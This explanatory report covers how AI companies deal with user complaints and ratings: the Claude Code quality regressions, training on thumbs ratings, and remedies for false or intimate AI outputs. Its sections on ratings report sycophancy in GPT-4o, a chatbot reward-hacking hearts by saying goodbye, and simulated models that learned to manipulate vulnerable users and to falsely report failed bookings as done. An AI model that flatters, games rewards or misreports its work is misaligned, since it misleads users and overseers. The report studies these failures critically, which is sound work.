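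How useful a complaint is to engineers therefore depends heavily on where people make it. A thumbs-down in Claude sends Anthropic the conversation, but a social media post saying that Claude has got worse may give engineers nothing to examine.

A company could ask people who complain publicly to share one relevant conversation, or look first at technical records that contain no conversation text. Giving engineers access to every conversation would be a poor solution, since most users have no fault to report and never agreed to that access. Anthropic promised to build tools for investigating community complaints without sacrificing privacy, but did not explain how the tools would work.

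Some users have good evidence of their own, though few customers could produce an analysis as large as the one by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD. On 2 April 2026 she filed a complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. VentureBeat reported that the complaint drew on 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions Claude takes, such as reading a file.

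### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

Laurenzo was one of many programmers who thought Claude Code had become careless. She found that it used to read several files before editing but now tended to start sooner, and concluded that it could not be trusted with complex engineering. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three separate changes.

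On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long Claude thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests suggested medium was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box, but users soon complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. The company then made the setting easier to find, but most people still kept the default. On 7 April it reversed the decision.

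Anthropic made this first change deliberately, partly because users had complained about delays. Users later complained about the change too. Both groups could have been right, because a single default can't suit both people who want quick answers to simple questions and people who want careful work on difficult ones.

The change on 26 March contained a bug. Claude normally has access to its earlier reasoning, including why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, to make resuming cheaper and quicker. Instead, the program deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. The bug probably also used up people's usage allowances faster. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

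On 16 April, alongside its new model Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing instructions one at a time, and found that this one lowered performance by 3% on one test. They withdrew it on 20 April.

Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March. As in 2025, the reports at first looked like normal variation, and neither the company's tests nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning had passed several human and automated code reviews. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the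 public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic thanked users who had run the `/feedback` command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online", and wrote that these users had ultimately allowed it to identify and fix the problems. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits.

The official account may be incomplete. Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to February, before the first of the three changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the postmortem does not confirm everything in her analysis, although the symptoms match closely. A Reddit user also claimed that instructions to be brief remained after Anthropic said it had removed the limit.

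Outside measurements were mixed. Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, close to the 50% and 51% it found for two older Claude models. If Veracode tested the models directly, it would have missed faults in the Claude Code program around them.

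### Criticism of Anthropic's silence

Many users were angrier about the company's response than about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Kennedy welcomed the postmortem but called the month-long wait "crummy".

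Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied publicly to complaints during this time. Nine days before the postmortem, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic had lowered the effort setting because of user feedback and had announced the change in a pop-up. He also argued that Laurenzo had probably misread part of her data, because Anthropic had hidden Claude's full reasoning from view without reducing it.

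That objection may have been correct for some of her figures. But by the time Nolan's article appeared, Anthropic had already fixed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning during sessions. Users heard why their evidence might be wrong well before they received a full account of the problem. Brunelle, in *The Claude Coding Vibes Are Getting Worse*, complains that Anthropic had marked widely shared GitHub issues as closed or "not planned" while the underlying concerns remained.

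Some customers suspected that Anthropic was saving money because it was short of computing power. The company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denied deliberately degrading its models and said the faults had specific technical causes. Outsiders cannot settle this from the postmortem alone. Anthropic says it made the change to idle sessions partly to cut costs, but this does not show that it knowingly accepted worse answers.

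LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer at the consultancy Digiterre, who wants companies to acknowledge that they are investigating even before they know the cause. This is reasonable. An early notice might be a false alarm, but it would stop people wasting days looking for mistakes in their own work. Companies could also use it to ask for the examples that engineers need.

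### Promises and repeated problems

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to develop tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use, and to build faster tools for investigating complaints. The table compares the faults in the two cases.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, with full rollout later | 30 |
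| Stray characters and code errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–18 |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Limits on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

In both the 2025 and 2026 incidents, Anthropic's staff mistook early reports for ordinary variation, tests missed what users had noticed, and overlapping faults produced confusing symptoms. Anthropic published its full postmortem 43 days after the first fault in 2025 and 50 days after the first change in 2026.

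But the 2025 faults were in the servers that run the models, while the 2026 faults were in the program built around the model. In 2026 Anthropic could "immediately confirm" that the servers were working properly. The improvements it promised in 2025 may therefore have worked for the servers without covering Claude Code's settings and instructions. It is also possible that the servers had no similar fault that spring.

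Anthropic's 2026 promises address this gap more directly. More employees will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. Engineers will run a broad set of tests on every change to the program's standing instructions, and will gradually introduce changes that might make Claude less intelligent. The company also set up an account on X to explain its product decisions.

No outside body checks whether Anthropic keeps these promises. Customers can compare one postmortem with the next, and they can impose real consequences by criticising the company or leaving. The threat of losing programmers to OpenAI may have encouraged Anthropic to explain itself. But customers could not demand the test results or the number of complaints, and Anthropic decided for itself when its explanation was complete, so the process meets only part of Bovens's definition of accountability.

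### When the deployer gets the report but cannot fix the fault

Claude Code users could complain directly to the company that made the changes, but a doctor whose hospital uses an AI scribe would normally complain to the hospital. If the scribe writes the wrong dose in a patient's notes, the hospital can correct the notes but has to ask the software vendor to fix the scribe. The vendor can change its own instructions to the model if they caused the error, but if the error came from the underlying model, the vendor has to pass the report to the model's developer.

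Information can be lost at each handoff. The hospital knows what the doctor said but may not know which model the vendor used that day. The developer knows the model but has never seen the patient's notes, and privacy law may prevent the hospital from sending them. The hospital could replace the patient's details with invented ones, check that the error still occurs, and send the altered case with the date, the software version and the correct dose. Any reply from the developer then has to go back through the vendor to the hospital and the doctor.

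Anthropic's response to a 2025 compiler bug shows how a handoff can work well. Other engineers maintain the compiler for Google's TPU chips, so Anthropic was the customer in this case. It sent them a short piece of code that reproduced the error on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. Without waiting for a fix, it switched to a slightly slower method that avoided the bug. A hospital usually cannot rewrite its software this way, but it can send an equally clear example and switch off the affected feature.

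The routing fault also affected companies that used Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service, although the share of requests misrouted there never exceeded 0.18%. Anthropic deployed its fix on 4 September but did not finish rolling it out on Amazon's service until about 18 September. Anthropic's public status notice listed only its own products as affected, so an Amazon customer who read it could reasonably have concluded that the fault did not affect them, unless Amazon told them otherwise.

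A good contract can prevent some of these problems. NIST's incident guide recommends that contracts with service providers define who is responsible for what, how information will flow and who has the authority to act. For example, a hospital could require its vendor to acknowledge urgent reports within a day, pass on notices from the model's developer and keep the records needed to investigate. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to allocate responsibilities along the AI supply chain, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. But a small clinic may have little power to negotiate such terms with a large vendor.

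Providers can compare reports from many customers, which is an important advantage. NIST points out that a service provider may notice an attack sooner than any single customer and use what it learns to protect the others. The same should be true of a faulty model, if hospitals forward their reports and their contracts let the vendor warn its other customers.

Deployers can also set rules for themselves. The State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026) tells the owner of an AI system to check, before continuing to use it, that a human will see any output that someone flags as wrong and that "repeated issues will change the system". An Oregon agency can arrange the human review itself, but if it bought the model from a supplier, it may have to rely on that supplier to make the changes.

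When the supplier will not or cannot fix the fault, the deployer can restrict the system or stop using it. NIST's playbook recommends retiring third-party systems that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance and preparing backup arrangements for those the organisation depends on. A hospital can switch off a dangerous AI scribe the same day if it has kept another way of writing notes. Otherwise, it may feel forced to keep using the scribe until the vendor responds.

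## Using ratings as a training signal

The fixes described so far start with someone working out what went wrong. Companies can also train models directly on ratings, so that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down changes the model without anyone finding out why the user clicked it.

### How a click becomes a reward

After a model has learned from a large amount of text, its developer usually trains it on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to many prompts, software scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, often combines several measures, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

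Most answers never get a rating, so a company that wants to train on ratings has to predict what users would have clicked. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta did this with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in its Meta AI chatbot, which users gave to only about 0.1% of messages. Meta trained a small model on a million past answers, a tenth of which had received a heart, to estimate the probability that a user would give one to a given answer. That estimate became part of the reward used to train the chatbot.

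Using a rating as a training signal is very different from treating it as a complaint. Developers can train a model using only the number, while someone investigating a complaint needs to know what went wrong and who else was affected. Training also changes the answers that everyone gets, including people who never rate anything.

The difference between user approval and accuracy matters most for errors that users like. If someone believes a false answer and clicks thumbs-up, training on that rating makes similar false answers more likely.

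### When flattery outscores candour

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. Using invented numbers, say the candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted user approval, and the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

The candid answer wins on the main reward alone. If the company adds approval at a weight of 0.5, the totals are:

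Candid: 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0

Flattering: 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.05

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.825 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The main reward is 0.2 higher for the candid answer, but a weight above 0.4 on the ratings is enough to outweigh that difference. The threshold would differ for other questions, so a weight that is harmless for recipes might produce flattery about business plans.

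Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the model's highest-scoring answers. For example, if 10% of a model's answers are sycophantic but 30% of its top-scoring answers are, stronger training on those scores will make the model more sycophantic. A developer can check for this before training by scoring a sample of answers.

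### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs ratings to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update was meant to handle user feedback, memory and fresher data better, among other things. OpenAI may have used ratings in training before, since its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, describes thumbs data as one of the ways the company teaches its models.

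Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and tracking measures such as thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the update.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the launch process had no specific test for it.

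OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well to it. It later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this change. If flattery earns more thumbs-ups, a model trained on thumbs-ups will flatter more and then do well in a test that counts them. The testers judged the model's behaviour in a different way, so their doubts deserved more weight than those of such a small group normally would.

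The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

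OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may have combined to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the problem. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Later research makes the suspicion about memory more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This does not establish what happened in GPT-4o, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time.

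### Meta's experiments with real users

Meta has published more detailed results from live products. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
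|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted.

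The 28% increase was also small in absolute terms, at about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues write that the model gained hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness. Their heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta paper, describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. This team was more cautious and concluded that predictions of user behaviour, including thumbs-ups, were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the predictor favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Some activities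 attract more positive ratings than others, so the predictor could base an answer's score on the activity instead of the answer's quality.

The team instead used the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward. It used predicted thumbs-ups only to rank candidate answers when choosing training examples.

A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, but one measure of active users' engagement with the chatbots fell by 2.9%. Partly because of this failure, the team now treats very high win rates as a warning and tries to keep them below 65%. However, its goal throughout was engagement, so even the successful versions were not necessarily more truthful or better for the people using them.

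### Users who are vulnerable, polite or mistaken

Average results from a live test can hide serious harm to a few people, as researchers had shown in simulations before the GPT-4o episode. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, these users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as using drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, it learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

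In another setting, a booking tool failed without the customer seeing the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because customers disliked hearing about errors. Williams and colleagues designed these situations to bring out manipulation, so the results do not show how often it would occur in a real product. But an A/B test that reports only average satisfaction could easily miss behaviour aimed at 2% of users.

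Ordinary politeness can also cause problems when ratings are used for training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations in which very small models worked during the day and trained at night. In most, the model shopped online for a simulated customer. When it trained only on purchases that actually matched the request, its score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week.

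Kongsilp then used a second model to judge success from the customers' reactions. One simulated customer wanted loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The shopping model bought nothing, but the customer thanked it warmly for trying, and the second model gave that reaction the highest possible score. Three of the five shopping models learned from reactions like this on the first night and almost stopped buying anything.

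An improved judge checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict before scoring it. With this judge, four of five models did nearly as well after two weeks as models trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, apparently because clear verdicts were too rare to learn from.

However accurately a system interprets customers' reactions, it cannot learn from them what the customers did not know. In a customer-service test where customers could not see whether the model had completed the task, 80% of the examples the model learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for.

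One customer who gives high ratings out of politeness would not ruin a commercial model trained on millions of ratings. But more ratings do not help if most people make the same mistake. For example, the concert organisers who believed the false summary about Ashley MacIsaac might well have given it a thumbs-up.

### Whether people really prefer flattery

This would matter less if users usually rewarded candour. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user. After a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, 81.9% of the accuracy-first version's final answers were correct, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

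In one of their two user studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the ordinary model, and people also found it less respectful and less trustworthy. However, the most sycophantic version did no better than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or a colder tone. If the tone was the problem, a company might be able to make an accurate model popular by giving it a warmer tone.

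In work done at Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues question whether human preferences favour flattery in general. Using three datasets in which people chose between answers, they compared how often people preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right.

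But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like. In Community Alignment, a project that sampled people from five countries to study their values, the gap was −2.3 points. A thumbs button is more like Chatbot Arena, because people rate answers to their own questions and nobody asks them to consider whether the answer is good for them. The evidence therefore supports being careful about whom a company asks and how, but it doesn't support giving up on human feedback.

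### Why companies use ratings anyway

Ratings come from users with real problems, which test designers cannot fully anticipate. Paid annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not share the public's priorities. OpenAI considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Companies can also use ratings to evaluate a model without making them part of its reward. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their heart predictor's forecasts for ten earlier versions of the chatbot and how those versions did with users. Meta could use the predictor to catch an unpopular update before release, alongside separate checks on accuracy and safety.

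Information about specific failures is often more useful than a score. Nie and colleagues noticed in user traffic that their chatbots answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. They collected examples of the failure and trained on corrected answers, which reduced the error rate on a set of difficult cases from 75% to 1.5%.

Written feedback gives a model more to learn from than a click. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that training on users' follow-up messages, together with their earlier conversations, improved models on both ordinary and reasoning tasks. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) combines customers' instructions with their purchase records and reports better recommendations than other training methods produced. The company can verify purchases, but they are an imperfect signal because people sometimes regret what they buy.

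### Safeguards and OpenAI's promises

A company that trains on ratings should keep complaints separate from preferences. A report of a dangerous answer should go to someone who can investigate it, whether or not the rating is used for training. In ChatGPT, complaints and preferences start with the same thumbs-down icon, so OpenAI has to separate them afterwards. It could also leave out ratings from people who couldn't have known whether the answer was right, or check those ratings against other records, for example by confirming that a booking exists.

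Expert reviewers can catch problems that users enjoy. AI reviewers are cheaper but less dependable. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but began to talk customers out of booking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can also introduce sycophancy. A small model was slightly more likely to agree inappropriately when trained on grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when trained on instructions that played those values down.

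Tests before launch help only if they cover the right situations and a bad result can stop the launch. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues studied often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to training improved the test scores without removing much of the harmful behaviour. A company therefore also needs to test its model on conversations like the ones it trained on, including conversations with vulnerable users.

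After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to announce updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, it said it was changing how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward or to keep complaints out of that data.

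By 2 May 2025 OpenAI had restored the old model and was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. The posts describe most of the other measures as plans, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI carried them out. Results from Naveed and Fain suggest that sycophancy remained a problem in 2026. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini sided with users' stated views 71.7% to 79.9% of the time on three sets of questions, where 50% would be neutral. But Naveed and Fain tested the model outside ChatGPT, and a model can pass a launch test and still be fairly sycophantic.

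The promise to block launches is especially hard to check, because the public sees only the models that OpenAI releases. OpenAI also does not say in its posts how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had in the reward, so the people who gave them cannot tell how much their ratings contributed to the problem.

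## Remedies for the people who complain

OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within days, which protected later users but did not help anyone who had already acted on the flattering version's advice. A remedy puts things right, as far as possible, for someone a system has already harmed. Companies have commercial reasons to repair their products but weaker reasons to provide remedies, which cost money and usually help one person at a time.

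### What a person might want

The main remedies are:

- Explanation: the company tells the person what went wrong and why.
- Correction: it replaces a false statement with a true one.
- Removal: it takes down the text or image.
- Refund: it returns what a customer paid for a faulty service.
- Compensation: it pays for other losses, such as cancelled work.
- Human review: a member of staff reconsiders something that software decided or wrote.
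- Promise of non-repetition: it commits to changes that should prevent the same harm, preferably ones that outsiders can check.

Many people need more than one of these remedies. Removing the false summary about Ashley MacIsaac did not make up for his cancelled concert, so he also needed compensation. A refund would have been useless to him because he had not bought anything. Refunds suit paying customers better, and Anthropic gave them something similar when it reset usage limits after the Claude Code faults, though a reset does not compensate a programmer for days spent repairing bad code.

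Under Principle 22 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a business that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. The principles are not legally binding, and they do not call for companies to handle everything themselves. *Pillar 3*, Shift's guide to the section on remedies, describes courts and other state bodies as the foundation and a company's own complaint process as a source of early help.

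### What happened to people who complained about AI companions

Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) describe how some of these early complaints went in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. In November 2025 they interviewed 20 adults who had regularly talked to AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner, for between four months and five years. Some used dedicated products such as Replika and Nomi.AI, and others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

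One participant wanted help processing emotions, but their Nomi.AI companion kept bringing up a sexual fetish. They contacted support and tried every trick they could find on Reddit, then deleted the companion after two or three weeks. They said that when people raised such problems in companion forums, the lead developer would suggest that the user had prompted the behaviour or secretly wanted it. They also described developers deleting negative posts and blocking people who asked questions in good faith.

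Another participant complained to Replika and received what they called a "wall of legalese" from a moderator, who suggested they had probably tried to jailbreak the chatbot. A third filed a formal complaint against OpenAI under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a law against disability discrimination, and said the company had ignored it for more than a month.

A company could settle some disputes about who started a sexual conversation by reading it, if the user agreed. Blaming the user without checking is unfair, and the company may miss a real fault.

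The participant who complained about OpenAI also objected to a safety measure that had switched ChatGPT to a noticeably different tone, with a blue badge under the answer. The participant "felt stigmatized just for having a feeling". Others were distressed when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model they were attached to. A change that protects some users can harm others, who may want human review of the decision, or at least some warning. Eom and colleagues suggest that companies notify users of major model changes and let them appeal disruptive safety measures.

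Twenty interviews cannot show how often companies ignore complaints, and only a few participants described this. All 20 came from Reddit communities for people interested in AI companions, which probably left out many who had given up after a bad experience. The researchers also chose to accept participants' accounts without outside verification, so the interviews cannot show what the companies did internally, or whether anyone at OpenAI read the disability complaint. They are better evidence of how a dismissive reply can add to the original harm.

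### Measuring ChatGPT's process against Principle 31

Principle 31 of the UN principles gives eight criteria for complaint processes outside the courts. The criteria grew out of five pilot projects, according to Shift, a non-profit that advises on business and human rights. The table applies the criteria to the ways of reporting a ChatGPT output.

| Criterion | What it requires | How ChatGPT compares |
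|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the process, and someone is accountable for its fairness | OpenAI judges complaints about its own product |
| Accessible | The people it is meant for know about it and can get help | Anyone can use the web form, but OpenAI's content form was long and did not allow anonymity |
| Predictable | The procedure is clear, with an approximate time for each stage | It is clear where to click, but one user reported more than a month of silence after a formal complaint |
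| Equitable | Complainants can get the information and advice they need | OpenAI has the usage records, and the complainant may have one screenshot |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public can see how well the process works | In a 2023 survey, few people who had written feedback comments had received any follow-up |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | OpenAI may be unable to correct false personal data |
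| A source of learning | The company uses complaints to prevent further harm | OpenAI added sycophancy tests after complaints about GPT-4o |
| Based on dialogue | The company consults the people who use the process and discusses complaints with them | The reporting controls collect one person's account and do not offer a discussion |

ChatGPT does best on learning, which also benefits OpenAI. It does worst on legitimacy, because OpenAI decides whether to offer a remedy and would have to pay for it. The evidence on transparency is weak because the survey is old and covers ordinary comments as well as complaints.

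Meeting all eight criteria would not guarantee a good result. A United Nations report on access to remedy points out that the principles set standards for complaint processes but don't explain what makes a remedy effective. For example, a company could reply to every complaint politely and on time but reject them all.

Speed alone can also be misleading. In May 2026 the social network X promised Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average. X met the agreed times in its first quarterly report, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X was removing the illegal content.

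### Why false statements about people are hard to correct

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read a false claim that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The answer also included real personal details, which made the invented crime easier to connect to him. "Some think that there is no smoke without fire," he said in a statement quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

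If a bank has the wrong date of birth for a customer, an employee can find the record and change it. A language model has no separate record for each person. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which together determine which words are likely to come next. The model uses the same weights for every subject and generates a new answer each time, so a false story about someone may not exist until a user asks the question that produces it.

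Removing false documents from the training data may not help. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a court reporter who was falsely named in ChatGPT's output as the perpetrator of crimes he had only written about. The model could have wrongly connected his name to those crimes even if all of his articles were accurate.

OpenAI could try several kinds of repair:

1. It could filter prompts or answers that contain the person's name. This is quick, but it can also block true statements and affect other people with the same name. The association remains in the model, so a misspelling or a description without the name might still bring out the false story.
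2. It could make ChatGPT search the web before it answers. Good sources can then override what the model would otherwise say, but only when it searches and reads them correctly. Google's software used web pages when it confused MacIsaac with someone else.
3. It could fine-tune the model, which means giving it some extra training on correct answers. This may work for the questions in the training examples and fail when someone phrases the question differently.
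4. It could train a new model. This can take months and is far too expensive to do for one person, and the new model may invent something else.

It is also hard to check whether a correction has worked, because a system that rarely produced a false story may not repeat it in dozens of attempts even if nothing has changed.

noyb, an Austrian privacy group, has challenged OpenAI over this problem twice. In April 2024 it complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. It had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, but OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data and could only block certain prompts, as noyb's *AI hallucinations* and heise online both report.

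noyb (2025) sent Holmen's complaint to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. The complaint relies on the accuracy rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law. According to a news report on Youboox, noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model.

By then ChatGPT had stopped repeating the murder story. According to heise online, noyb attributed this to web search, so OpenAI may not have changed the model specifically for Holmen.

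Ireland's data protection regulator took over the 2024 complaint from its Austrian counterpart and was still handling it in March 2025. It is unclear whether either complaint has since led to a decision.

A decision would be useful because the two men need different things. Blocking the murder story would give Holmen most of what he needs, since nobody has a good reason to read it. But blocking a question about a public figure's birthday does not give anyone the right date. If a regulator accepts blocking as a substitute for correction, companies will have little reason to develop anything better.

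### Intimate images of people who never used the system

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X used the chatbot Grok to alter photos of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000. Reuters found that Grok continued to make sexualised images even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

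The people in the images had not written the prompts and might never have used Grok, so a thumbs-down button did not help them. They needed Grok to stop making the images, and they needed X and other sites to remove the ones already circulating.

The US Take It Down Act deals mainly with the second problem. It covers intimate images that someone shares without the subject's consent, whether they are real or made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, the platforms it covers have had to provide a removal process, which works as follows:

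1. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends a signed written request. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains that it must identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, say that the person believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual, and include contact details.
2. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.
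3. If the platform does not comply, the person can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

The FTC can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026), so a platform that ignored 100 requests could owe about $5.3 million if each counted as a violation. The agency wants platforms to make requests easy to track, for example by giving each one a number. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also said that platforms should explain any refusal to remove an image. This would make the process much more useful to complainants, but Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026) notes that his guidance goes beyond the text of the Act.

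To prepare for the deadline, the FTC wrote to at least 15 large companies. X was among them, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). On 20 May the agency warned 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to make clothed people look naked. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the sites allegedly gave people no way to request removal. The FTC did not name the sites, and its letters were not formal findings that they had broken the law.

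The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, and federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). But as of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced a case against a platform for breaking the 48-hour rule. In September, it was still asking the public to report platforms that missed the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). A credible threat of fines may have improved compliance, but there is no good public evidence of how many requests platforms fulfil on time.

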